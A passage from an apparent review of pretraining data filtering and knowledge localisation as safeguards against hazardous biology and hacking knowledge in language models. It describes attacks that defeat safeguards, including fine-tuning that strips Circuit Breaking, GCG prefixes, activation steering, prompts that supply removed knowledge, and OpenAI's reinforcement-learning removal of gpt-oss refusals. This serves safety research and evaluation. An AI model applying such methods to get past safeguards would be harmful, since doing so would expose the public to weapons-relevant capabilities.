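General abilities held up surprisingly well, given that about a twelfth of the web documents were removed. The Strong Filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the Weak Filter hardly lowered it. The Weak Filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably mostly noise, since the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on that test in another table of the paper. A model trained under a third arrangement, with the classifier used in both stages of training, scored 25.7% on the cloze test and 43.9% on MMLU, so the choice of arrangement seems to matter less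 than having a filter at all.

These results don't show how filtering affects harmless knowledge of virology. RMU had lowered a model's score on introductory virology to below chance, and a filter that removes hepatitis studies might have a similar effect. The team's separate biology score covers MMLU's high-school and college questions but leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. Medical users would be most likely to notice the filter in those two subjects.

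### Attacks through the prompt and the activations

Two attacks left the weights unchanged. In the first, the prompt contained sixteen questions from the same field with their correct answers, followed by the real question. The second used GCG to search for a single nonsense prefix that would make the model answer correctly, using 32 questions that weren't in the test. The filtered models leaked less than the unfiltered one under both attacks. They did better than Circuit Breaking against the prefix but worse against the sixteen examples.

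The search for the prefix ran for only 20 steps, so this was a light attack. But a prompt can only bring out what a model knows, so longer searches seem less promising against a filtered model than against a model trained with RMU, where Łucki and colleagues had 39 points of hidden accuracy to recover.

A third attack altered the activations directly at five points in the network and was again tuned on 32 other questions. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but barely changed their cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack. That would fit these results, since 32 questions can't contain the answers to hundreds of others.

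### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The team next fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The biology score of the unfiltered model with Circuit Breaking quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

This result is the clearest evidence in the paper that filtering and post-training safeguards do different things. Researchers had already shown that training on a little harmless text could restore an unlearned model's score, and had argued that the knowledge must have been there all along. The filtered models gained nothing from the same training, which rules out the alternative explanation that further training on decent text raises any model's WMDP score. The training uncovered knowledge that Circuit Breaking had hidden, and the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

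Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, which could accidentally remove the safeguard that Circuit Breaking provides.

### Fine-tuning on the hazardous papers

For the main attack, the team trained each model on WMDP's forget set, which includes the papers that the test questions were based on. Each run went through the papers twice, covering about 300 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. The team did four runs per model, two that updated all the weights and two that trained only a small set of added weights.

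Every model's score rose. The model with Circuit Breaking was back at the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the training. The filtered models improved gradually and were still noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end of the runs. The paper plots these results as curves without printing the final scores, so the size of the gap can only be estimated.

The filtered models improved because they were learning new material from papers that contain the answers, so the rise doesn't mean what it meant for RMU. They learned surprisingly slowly. After two passes over the exam's source material, they still scored below a model that had learned its biology from ordinary pretraining.

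O'Brien and colleagues set a modest standard, counting a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model's score stays below the unfiltered baseline after the attack. They prefer "resistance" to "robustness" because they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford announcement, saying the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the team's own curves show that the filtered models did acquire some of the knowledge.

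The main claim of "Deep Ignorance" is that filtering resists fine-tuning more than ten times as well as existing safeguards. The comparison is based on the number of fine-tuning steps, and earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. But the amount of text in a step varies. The team's attack ran for 10,000 steps of 16 samples, or 160,000 samples in total. The largest earlier attacks in its survey ran for at most 1,000 steps of 64 samples or 500 steps of 128, which is 64,000 samples either way. Measured in samples, the new attack was therefore two and a half times as large. It was still a harder test than any published in detail before, and when it ended, the filtered models remained more resistant than models with other safeguards.

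Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues say that this is "not a very large amount". One run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, compared with five days on 128 for the original pretraining. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They also note that their attacks set only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

The researchers hope attackers will run short of good data. They note that WMDP, a proxy for truly dangerous text, cost more than $200,000 to make, and that the dangerous text itself should be harder to assemble. This is plausible for secret or unpublished know-how, but less convincing for the kind of material in the experiment, because the forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and the $200,000 also paid for the test questions. O'Brien has since written in *Kyle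 O'Brien's Shortform* that he hopes to use his work on this topic as a case study in keeping well-meant safety research from doing net harm.

The quality of the data mattered. In a further test, the team fine-tuned models on 80,000 documents that its filter had removed, choosing those the classifier had scored highest. The models learned less from these than from the same number of tokens of WMDP papers, especially as measured by the cloze test. The paper acknowledges that an attacker with everything the filter removed would probably do better, which is one reason the team didn't release the removed text.

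### Teaching false biology

The team also tested whether teaching a model false information would help more than leaving it ignorant. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version introduced plausible errors that a layperson wouldn't notice. The other replaced facts about pathogens with high-school vocabulary about cells, which made the text close to nonsense. The team mixed these texts into the annealing data for a model trained with the Strong Filter.

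The false papers didn't work. They slightly slowed the models' recovery on multiple-choice questions under attack, but gave no benefit on the other tests and often raised scores on dangerous biology. The team suspects that the papers, despite their deliberate errors, made the models familiar enough with the look of the subject to guess better. If so, this is another reason to distrust small changes in WMDP scores, including those that favour filtering.

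### Putting the papers back in the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a user could defeat even perfect removal of knowledge from a model by supplying that knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models made it possible to test this. The team had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the forget set, each with its answer in the abstract. The models took the test twice, once closed-book and once open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

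The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions, but they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included a relevant abstract. The small remaining gap may be because the filtered models lack background knowledge that helps in understanding an abstract.

The argument holds, at least for looking things up. The team wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so a model needed good reading comprehension but very little knowledge of biology. Helping someone carry out a long laboratory procedure, or explaining why it went wrong, depends much more on knowledge that isn't in the supplied text. The test doesn't cover these tasks, and a filtered model might well be worse at them.

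O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can find the dangerous text with a search tool, the user could have found it with the same tool, so the model may contribute little. They also think the weakness could be useful, because a company that keeps its weights private could filter its model and then connect it to a database of dual-use research only for users it trusts. Li and colleagues had proposed serving two models for this purpose, but with filtering, one model and a restricted database might be enough.

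Circuit Breaking can stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When the team added it to the filtered models, the models could no longer answer well even with the abstract in the prompt, because the abstract itself triggered the disruption. The combination also resisted the sixteen-example prompts and the altered activations better than filtering alone, and perhaps resisted fine-tuning slightly better. Filtering holds up under fine-tuning, where Circuit Breaking does not, but it needs Circuit Breaking to protect against information in the prompt.

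An attacker can exploit both weaknesses in turn. When the team fine-tuned the protected models and then gave them the open-book test, no combination of defences withstood the attack. This is unsurprising, because fine-tuning removes the Circuit Breaking and leaves a filtered model that can still use information in its prompt. In an open-weight model, Circuit Breaking therefore stops only people who do not modify the model. Combining it with filtering is more useful on a company's own servers, where outsiders cannot freely fine-tune the weights.

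### Knowledge and behaviour

The success with biology contrasts with experiments on toxic text from the same year, in which Maini and colleagues filtered harmful and abusive material out of pretraining data and found that the resulting chat models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien's team ran its own attacks on two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion weights. Scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating fuller compliance with harmful requests.

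| Attack | Unfiltered | Filtered for harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Nonsense prefix found by GCG | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Altering the activations | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model scored zero without an attack and under two of the attacks, the nonsense prefix and the altered activations, but those two barely worked on the unfiltered model either. Examples in the prompt worked better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one, and fine-tuning worked about equally well on both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against *knowledge*, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, but not against *propensities* such as rudeness or willingness to comply with bad requests. A model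 can learn a propensity from a few examples because a propensity, unlike knowledge of a flu virus mutation, requires no particular facts.

The team presents this as a guess, based on two quite different sets of models. It fits the results, and if it is right, developers can't use filtering as a substitute for teaching a model to refuse. It also leaves open whether filtering would work for cybersecurity. The team filtered only biology, and a keyword list for hacking would have to keep nearly all the ordinary code that a model learns to program from.

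## August 2025 to November 2026: AI developers take up filtering

Some companies had filtered hazardous text out of their training data before O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiment, but they had said little about it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company used classifiers to remove material from GPT-4o's training data, including violence, hateful content and anything that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI regarded this as an extra layer of defence. It did most of its safety work after pretraining because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on nuance and context.

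Google described its filtering more vaguely. It wrote in *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on a family of open-weight models, that it had done "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, and it repeated the sentence in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The content policies listed beside that sentence cover child abuse, personal information, hate speech, sexual content, bad medical advice and instructions for harmful activities, but don't name weapons. Google therefore seems to have aimed its filter mainly at things a model shouldn't say, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works poorly for that purpose.

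None of this allowed outsiders to judge whether the filters worked. When O'Brien and colleagues announced their results, they complained that no developer had described its filtering methods, how much data it removed or how this affected the model. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, as saying of the large companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published some evidence about whether filtering worked.

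### OpenAI attacks its own open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. It had filtered their pretraining data with the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, focusing on what it calls "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI mentions the filter, then warns that malicious actors can still fine-tune the models.

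OpenAI's researchers therefore played the attacker before the release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an opponent with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The biology attack had two parts:

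1. *Removing refusals.* They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little harm to its general abilities.
2. *Training on biology.* They gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for solving biology problems. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, material collected with experts, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find.

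They compared the result with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

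In one test, models answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned version was below the High capability threshold, and the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

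Similar training in hacking achieved little. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but it still solved none of their simulated network attacks without hints. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. In August 2025, the model's weakness at long tasks therefore limited the danger from hacking, but developers were working hard to fix it.

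Wallace and colleagues also tested whether reducing the biology data in pretraining had made gpt-oss worse at biology. Besides reusing the CBRN filters, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a closed-weight model that matches gpt-oss on general tests. The researchers removed o4-mini's refusals and expected it to beat gpt-oss at biology, but the two did about equally well. They concluded that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins". O'Brien calls these OpenAI's "negative results" and finds them hard to reconcile with his own positive results.

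The two sets of results conflict less than that suggests, because OpenAI's comparison tested the effect of cutting several biology datasets by about half. A filter tries to remove every document that contains a dangerous fact, while halving a dataset usually leaves some. If a fact appears in five documents and the developer discards each with probability one half, the chance of discarding all five is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the CBRN filters if OpenAI used them on o4-mini's data too, which seems likely for a model built after GPT-4o. In addition, gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data.

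Wallace and colleagues suggest, more encouragingly, that an attacker may not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss more pretraining on biology. They didn't test restoring the documents that the CBRN filters had removed, which they list as something that might make the model more dangerous. They also report that most of the fine-tuned model's gains in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, neither of which filtering prevents.

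### Anthropic compares filters

Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, on 19 August. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) say that removing harmful information after pretraining is difficult, citing work by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues. They also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to reducing the risk that its models help people build weapons of mass destruction.

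They tried six ways to detect CBRN content, which fall into five types:

| Type | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, decides whether the document is harmful |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, applies a written set of rules (a "constitution") |
| Holdout loss | If a model steeped in hazardous text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does, the document counts as harmful |
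| FastText | A very cheap classifier looks at single words and pairs of words |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely terms from a list of hazardous names occur |

They had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. Its answers to WMDP questions served as harmful documents, and its answers to MMLU's chemistry and biology questions served as harmless ones. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The prompted Sonnet classifier scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and the small fine-tuned one came second at 0.94.

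Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues ran the small classifier on every document. They compared three filters by pretraining models on the text each one left. The first used only the small classifier. The second also used the list of names to flag documents, which brought no consistent improvement. The third combined the small classifier with the prompted Sonnet classifier in two steps.

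The two-step filter failed. Models trained on its output did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text, even though the Sonnet classifier had won the earlier comparison. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that examples convey what counts as harmful better than written rules do. The earlier comparison may also have favoured Sonnet because Sonnet had written the documents it was sorting. A classifier's test score was a poor guide to its effect on a trained model, which the researchers discovered only by pretraining models.

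They chose the small classifier alone and compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. To keep the number of documents equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a reduction of 33% "relative", because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

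$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=1-\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.33.$$

The calculation is fair, since random guessing earns 25 points, but it makes a drop of 2.9 points sound large. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. The percentage reduction is also imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44% if the 0.4 points are standard errors. By the same calculation, the Strong Filter of O'Brien and colleagues achieved a 46% reduction on multiple-choice biology questions, starting from a model that scored further above chance.

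The filtered model showed no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics varied too much between thresholds to show a pattern.

The failure of unlearning under fine-tuning was one reason for the study, but the study didn't test fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues left that to future work, along with testing what happens when the prompt supplies the missing information, and pointed to the tests O'Brien and colleagues had just published.

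### Meta and Moonshot in 2026

Meta said that pretraining data filtering, safety training and guardrails around the model together enabled Muse Spark, which it launched in 2026, to refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons. Crediting the filter for refusals is odd, because filtering removes knowledge and doesn't teach a model to refuse. A refusal rate is also little evidence that the filter worked, because it doesn't measure how much hazardous knowledge someone could get from Muse Spark by bypassing its refusals.

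A small group of specialists was involved in both unlearning and filtering. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on a later version of the model, lists Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue as its contacts. Both had worked on the WMDP paper that introduced RMU, as had Anjali Gopal, one of the researchers on Anthropic's filtering experiment. This doesn't show that they had given up on unlearning.

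Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, extended filtering to hacking. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company set 24 October for the announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion weights that anyone could later download. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found hacking material in the midtraining text, which is used near the end of pretraining, and in the reinforcement learning environments, where the model practises tasks. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the general programming material.

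Removing practice tasks goes beyond the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. It makes sense for cybersecurity because finding and exploiting software flaws is a skill that a model can improve by trial and error, even without texts on the subject. The same reports don't describe any filtering of the much larger corpus used earlier in pretraining. If Moonshot didn't filter that corpus, the model could still have been trained on a great deal of text about hacking.

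K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. The failure rate therefore doubled, but the model still succeeded at most of the test. It also did better than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express, so the measures removed less hacking ability than the new model had gained. O'Brien thinks the results "seem pretty weak", and he is right, judging by these figures.

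Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores when the company announced them. The most important test for an open-weight model is whether fine-tuning on hacking tasks restores the missing ability. Other researchers could run that test once Moonshot published the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November.

Ordinary safeguards had already proved insufficient for the predecessor, Kimi K3. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a preliminary assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026. Forkast reports that K3's safeguards failed to stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations, and that Moonshot released the weights four days later. The British institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails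 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

Anthropic cited the failures of unlearning as a reason for filtering, as did researchers in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But OpenAI was already using its CBRN filters in GPT-4o, and described them only as one more layer of protection. The failure of unlearning therefore helps explain why researchers began to study filtering seriously, but not why companies first used it.

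Open releases were a stronger motive for Moonshot than for OpenAI. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". OpenAI said it filtered the gpt-oss data to make the models safer, but didn't say that open weights made this more necessary. It had already used the same filters on GPT-4o, a closed model, so openness can't have been its original reason for filtering. Openness probably explains the extra cut to the biology datasets, since OpenAI hadn't made that cut for o4-mini.

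Rising capabilities probably increased the pressure to filter. O'Brien and colleagues recount that in 2025 Google warned that a coming version of Gemini might give novices dangerous help, Anthropic said it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as a High biological risk as a precaution. These warnings concerned closed-weight models, and none was a stated reason for filtering, but they made it harder to justify leaving hazardous knowledge in a model and relying on refusals.

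Moonshot may also have been under political pressure. The week before its announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. The timing suggests a connection, especially after the assessment of K3, but Moonshot cited neither event as its reason. It could have prepared the new training data before China published the draft controls.

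Low cost may have motivated developers to filter, given how little computation O'Brien and colleagues had needed, but no developer clearly said so. In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues ruled out using Sonnet to read the full corpus because of the cost, but this doesn't show that low cost persuaded the company to filter.

*Deep Ignorance* can't have prompted the work on gpt-oss or Anthropic's experiment, because all three appeared within weeks of each other and pretraining takes longer than that. It could have influenced Moonshot, which acted fourteen months later, but this is only a guess.

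### Should closed-weight developers filter?

A company that keeps its weights private has defences that the developer of an open-weight model lacks. It can block dangerous requests, ban users and update its classifiers when someone finds a new jailbreak. It also has more to lose from filtering its pretraining data, because its customers include scientists who use the knowledge a filter would remove to make vaccines.

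The case for filtering anyway is that these other defences sometimes fail. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a determined attacker may get past the company's refusals and classifiers to knowledge that is still in the model. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Filtering would also limit the damage if somebody stole the weights, since a thief can discard every safeguard that runs outside the model.

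Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants to offer advanced virology only to a vetted laboratory has to train two models. Anthropic considers this prohibitively expensive for the largest models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

An employee who works on Anthropic's safeguards has said that the company looked into filtering against chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right approach. Removing only text directly about weapons had little effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing much of the biology and chemistry in the training data. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at researching with search tools.

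This is a serious objection from people with access to much larger models than O'Brien and colleagues could train, but it is hard to evaluate because they gave no figures. Results could depend on how carefully the company built the filters and whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless biology texts. The objection's claim about search tools is better supported, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well once the prompt contained the missing information. But a company that runs the search tool can restrict what it retrieves.

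How much filtering harms science depends on who needs the filtered knowledge. Wybitul estimates that few queries concern pathogens, so most customers would probably hardly notice a filter, but those who did would include the biologists whose work is most valuable. Filtering cybersecurity knowledge would affect many more users, since every organisation that runs software needs to find its vulnerabilities, and a model that can't recognise an exploit is less useful for preventing one.

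Developers could reduce this loss without pretraining twice by training one filtered model for the public, then training a copy further on the removed text and offering it only to registered researchers. The fine-tuning attacks on the filtered models suggest that this is possible. However, those models relearned the removed material slowly, which protects an open-weight model but would make the specialist version of a closed-weight model more expensive to train.

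For a closed-weight developer, a narrow filter provides backup protection against jailbreaks and theft with few drawbacks, but a broad one is difficult to justify while the company can screen requests and decide whom to serve. A broad filter would be easier to justify if one training run could produce both filtered and unfiltered versions of the model, or if the filter could remove a dangerous passage without discarding the rest of the document.

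## December 2025 to November 2026: finer control during pretraining

Between December 2025 and November 2026, researchers looked for methods more precise than filtering whole documents. They tried collecting hazardous knowledge in weights they could later delete, filtering individual tokens, and using the discarded documents to train the model against the subject.

### Knowledge localisation

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. For each batch, the training software computes the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and then adjusts all the weights to lower that error. The model therefore stores what it learns about virology in the same weights as everything else. *Knowledge localisation* reserves some weights for the hazardous subject from the start, so that a developer can delete them after training.

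*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying technique, which sets chosen parts of the gradient to zero for chosen text. This lets the developer decide which weights learn from which text. The model still uses all its weights to make each prediction.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues pretrained a language model with 303 million weights, in which each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked learning through all but one of those numbers in most of the layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, although they had routed only "California". They call this *absorption*, meaning that routing a narrow set of examples also draws in related material.

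Absorption is the main reason to use localisation instead of filtering, because both methods need labels, and labels always miss some hazardous text. A filter does nothing about the text it misses, but with absorption, much of what the model learns from that text should also end up in the deletable weights. Cloud and colleagues tested absorption on a tiny model trained on children's stories. They added new neurons, routed stories about trees and forests to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the stories had labels, this removed the subject better than filtering did.

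### One run, two models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in December 2025 and tested how well it copes with labelling errors. Their version, Selective GradienT Masking or SGTM, reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In the main experiments this was one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. Training then treats text in three ways:

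1. *Text labelled hazardous.* The whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
2. *Text labelled harmless.* The software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. *Unlabelled text.* Training goes on as usual and can change any weight.

If $\theta_f$ is the reserved weights, $\theta_r$ the rest, $\ell$ the model's error and $\eta$ the size of a step, a step on labelled hazardous text is

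$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\ell, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r.$$

At the end of training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero. If the developer saves a copy first, one training run produces two models, one with the dual-use knowledge and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete version to trusted users such as medical researchers.

To control the labelling errors exactly, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it. At every error rate above zero, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering with the same labels. When 1% of the Spanish text was missed, SGTM came close to matching a perfect filter.

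They also measured how much the model learned from the missed text. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

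Little leaked probably because the labelled text trains the reserved weights to handle Spanish. Those weights then contribute most to the model's predictions on unlabelled Spanish, so they receive most of the correction. Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this: in a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger changes in the reserved weights than English text did. But Spanish also changed the other weights nearly as much as English did, so the size of the changes doesn't fully explain why so little leaked.

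The Spanish experiment was also an easy test of absorption, because the missed stories were a random sample and so looked just like the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss hazardous text in an unusual form, which may be harder to absorb.

A second experiment used naturally occurring labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the topic of 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article a single topic label, so articles under other topics could still contain some biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model did better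 than the broadly filtered model and worse than the narrowly filtered one. It had therefore learned some chemistry and medicine from the articles that only the broad filter removed, but less biology from them than the narrowly filtered model, which was also trained on them.

SGTM made training less efficient, and reaching the same level of general knowledge took 5% to 6% more computation.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models on equal amounts of biology and other text, a model unlearned with RMU matched the unfiltered model's performance on biology after 13 million biology tokens. The narrowly filtered model needed 85 million, and the broadly filtered and SGTM models each needed 92 million. These amounts are large relative to the whole corpus, which contained about 137 million biology tokens. SGTM's result may be partly due to its weaker general performance. When the researchers compared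 it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance, its recovery eventually matched the narrowly filtered model's.

These models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so all these results measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

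### One run, many models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended localisation to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds a small module for each subject beside the main block of hidden units in every layer. For an input $h_{\text{in}}$, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

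where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the main block, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training on virology papers, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the papers, but in the main experiment the core learned from them only half the time. On general text, the core always learns, and a random module is also on one time in five so that the core can work with or without a module. After training, the developer can switch on only the modules a particular user has permission to use.

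Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with none of these subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM took one run, and its results closely matched those of filtering. Users can turn on several modules at once, so four modules allow $2^4 = 16$ versions. The model did no worse on virology with all four modules on than with the virology module alone.

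They report results as a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The table gives average ratios from a smaller experiment on children's stories, with special subjects such as "Alien Encounters".

| Method | General stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
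|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with added weights for each topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics excluded from their training data, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other children's story. Comparing the last two columns shows that fine-tuning restored almost all of the performance the unlearned model had lost, while GRAM gained about as much as the filtered models.

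The third row is a simpler alternative to GRAM. The developer trains one model without any of the special subjects, freezes it and trains a small set of extra weights for each subject. This method lost some general ability on the stories but did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. It also takes only one full training run, so GRAM's added complexity is justified only if it has some other advantage.

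GRAM has an advantage when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and trained on the unlabelled text with every module on. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the simpler alternative, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. They attribute this to absorption but acknowledge that they haven't tested that explanation directly.

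Filtering also seemed to work better in larger models. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, and GRAM followed the same trend. A plausible reason is that small models improve on virology papers mainly by learning general English, which filtered models also learn, while larger models get more of their improvement from learning the virology itself. However, the researchers could afford only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

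The researchers' fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject. They also don't know whether the separation lasts when a developer trains the model to be an assistant, since that training could mix the knowledge back in.

Unlike filtering, localisation doesn't protect against theft if the developer keeps the modules, because anyone who steals a GRAM model with its modules gets all the hazardous knowledge. For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights.

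### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford kept the ordinary single model but made the filter more precise, filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. They had reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had learned basic French from occasional French quotations in English documents. A document filter can remove such passages only by discarding the rest of the document too.

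Researchers tried two ways to filter a token. Suppose a story contains the sentence "The nurse washed her hands, inserted the catheter and went back to her crossword", and a classifier marks "inserted the catheter" as medical.

- *Loss masking* leaves the phrase in place, and the model reads it when predicting the words that follow. But training never corrects the model's predictions of the phrase itself.
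- *Token removal* also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the phrase.

In both cases the training error leaves out the set $F$ of marked tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin F}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

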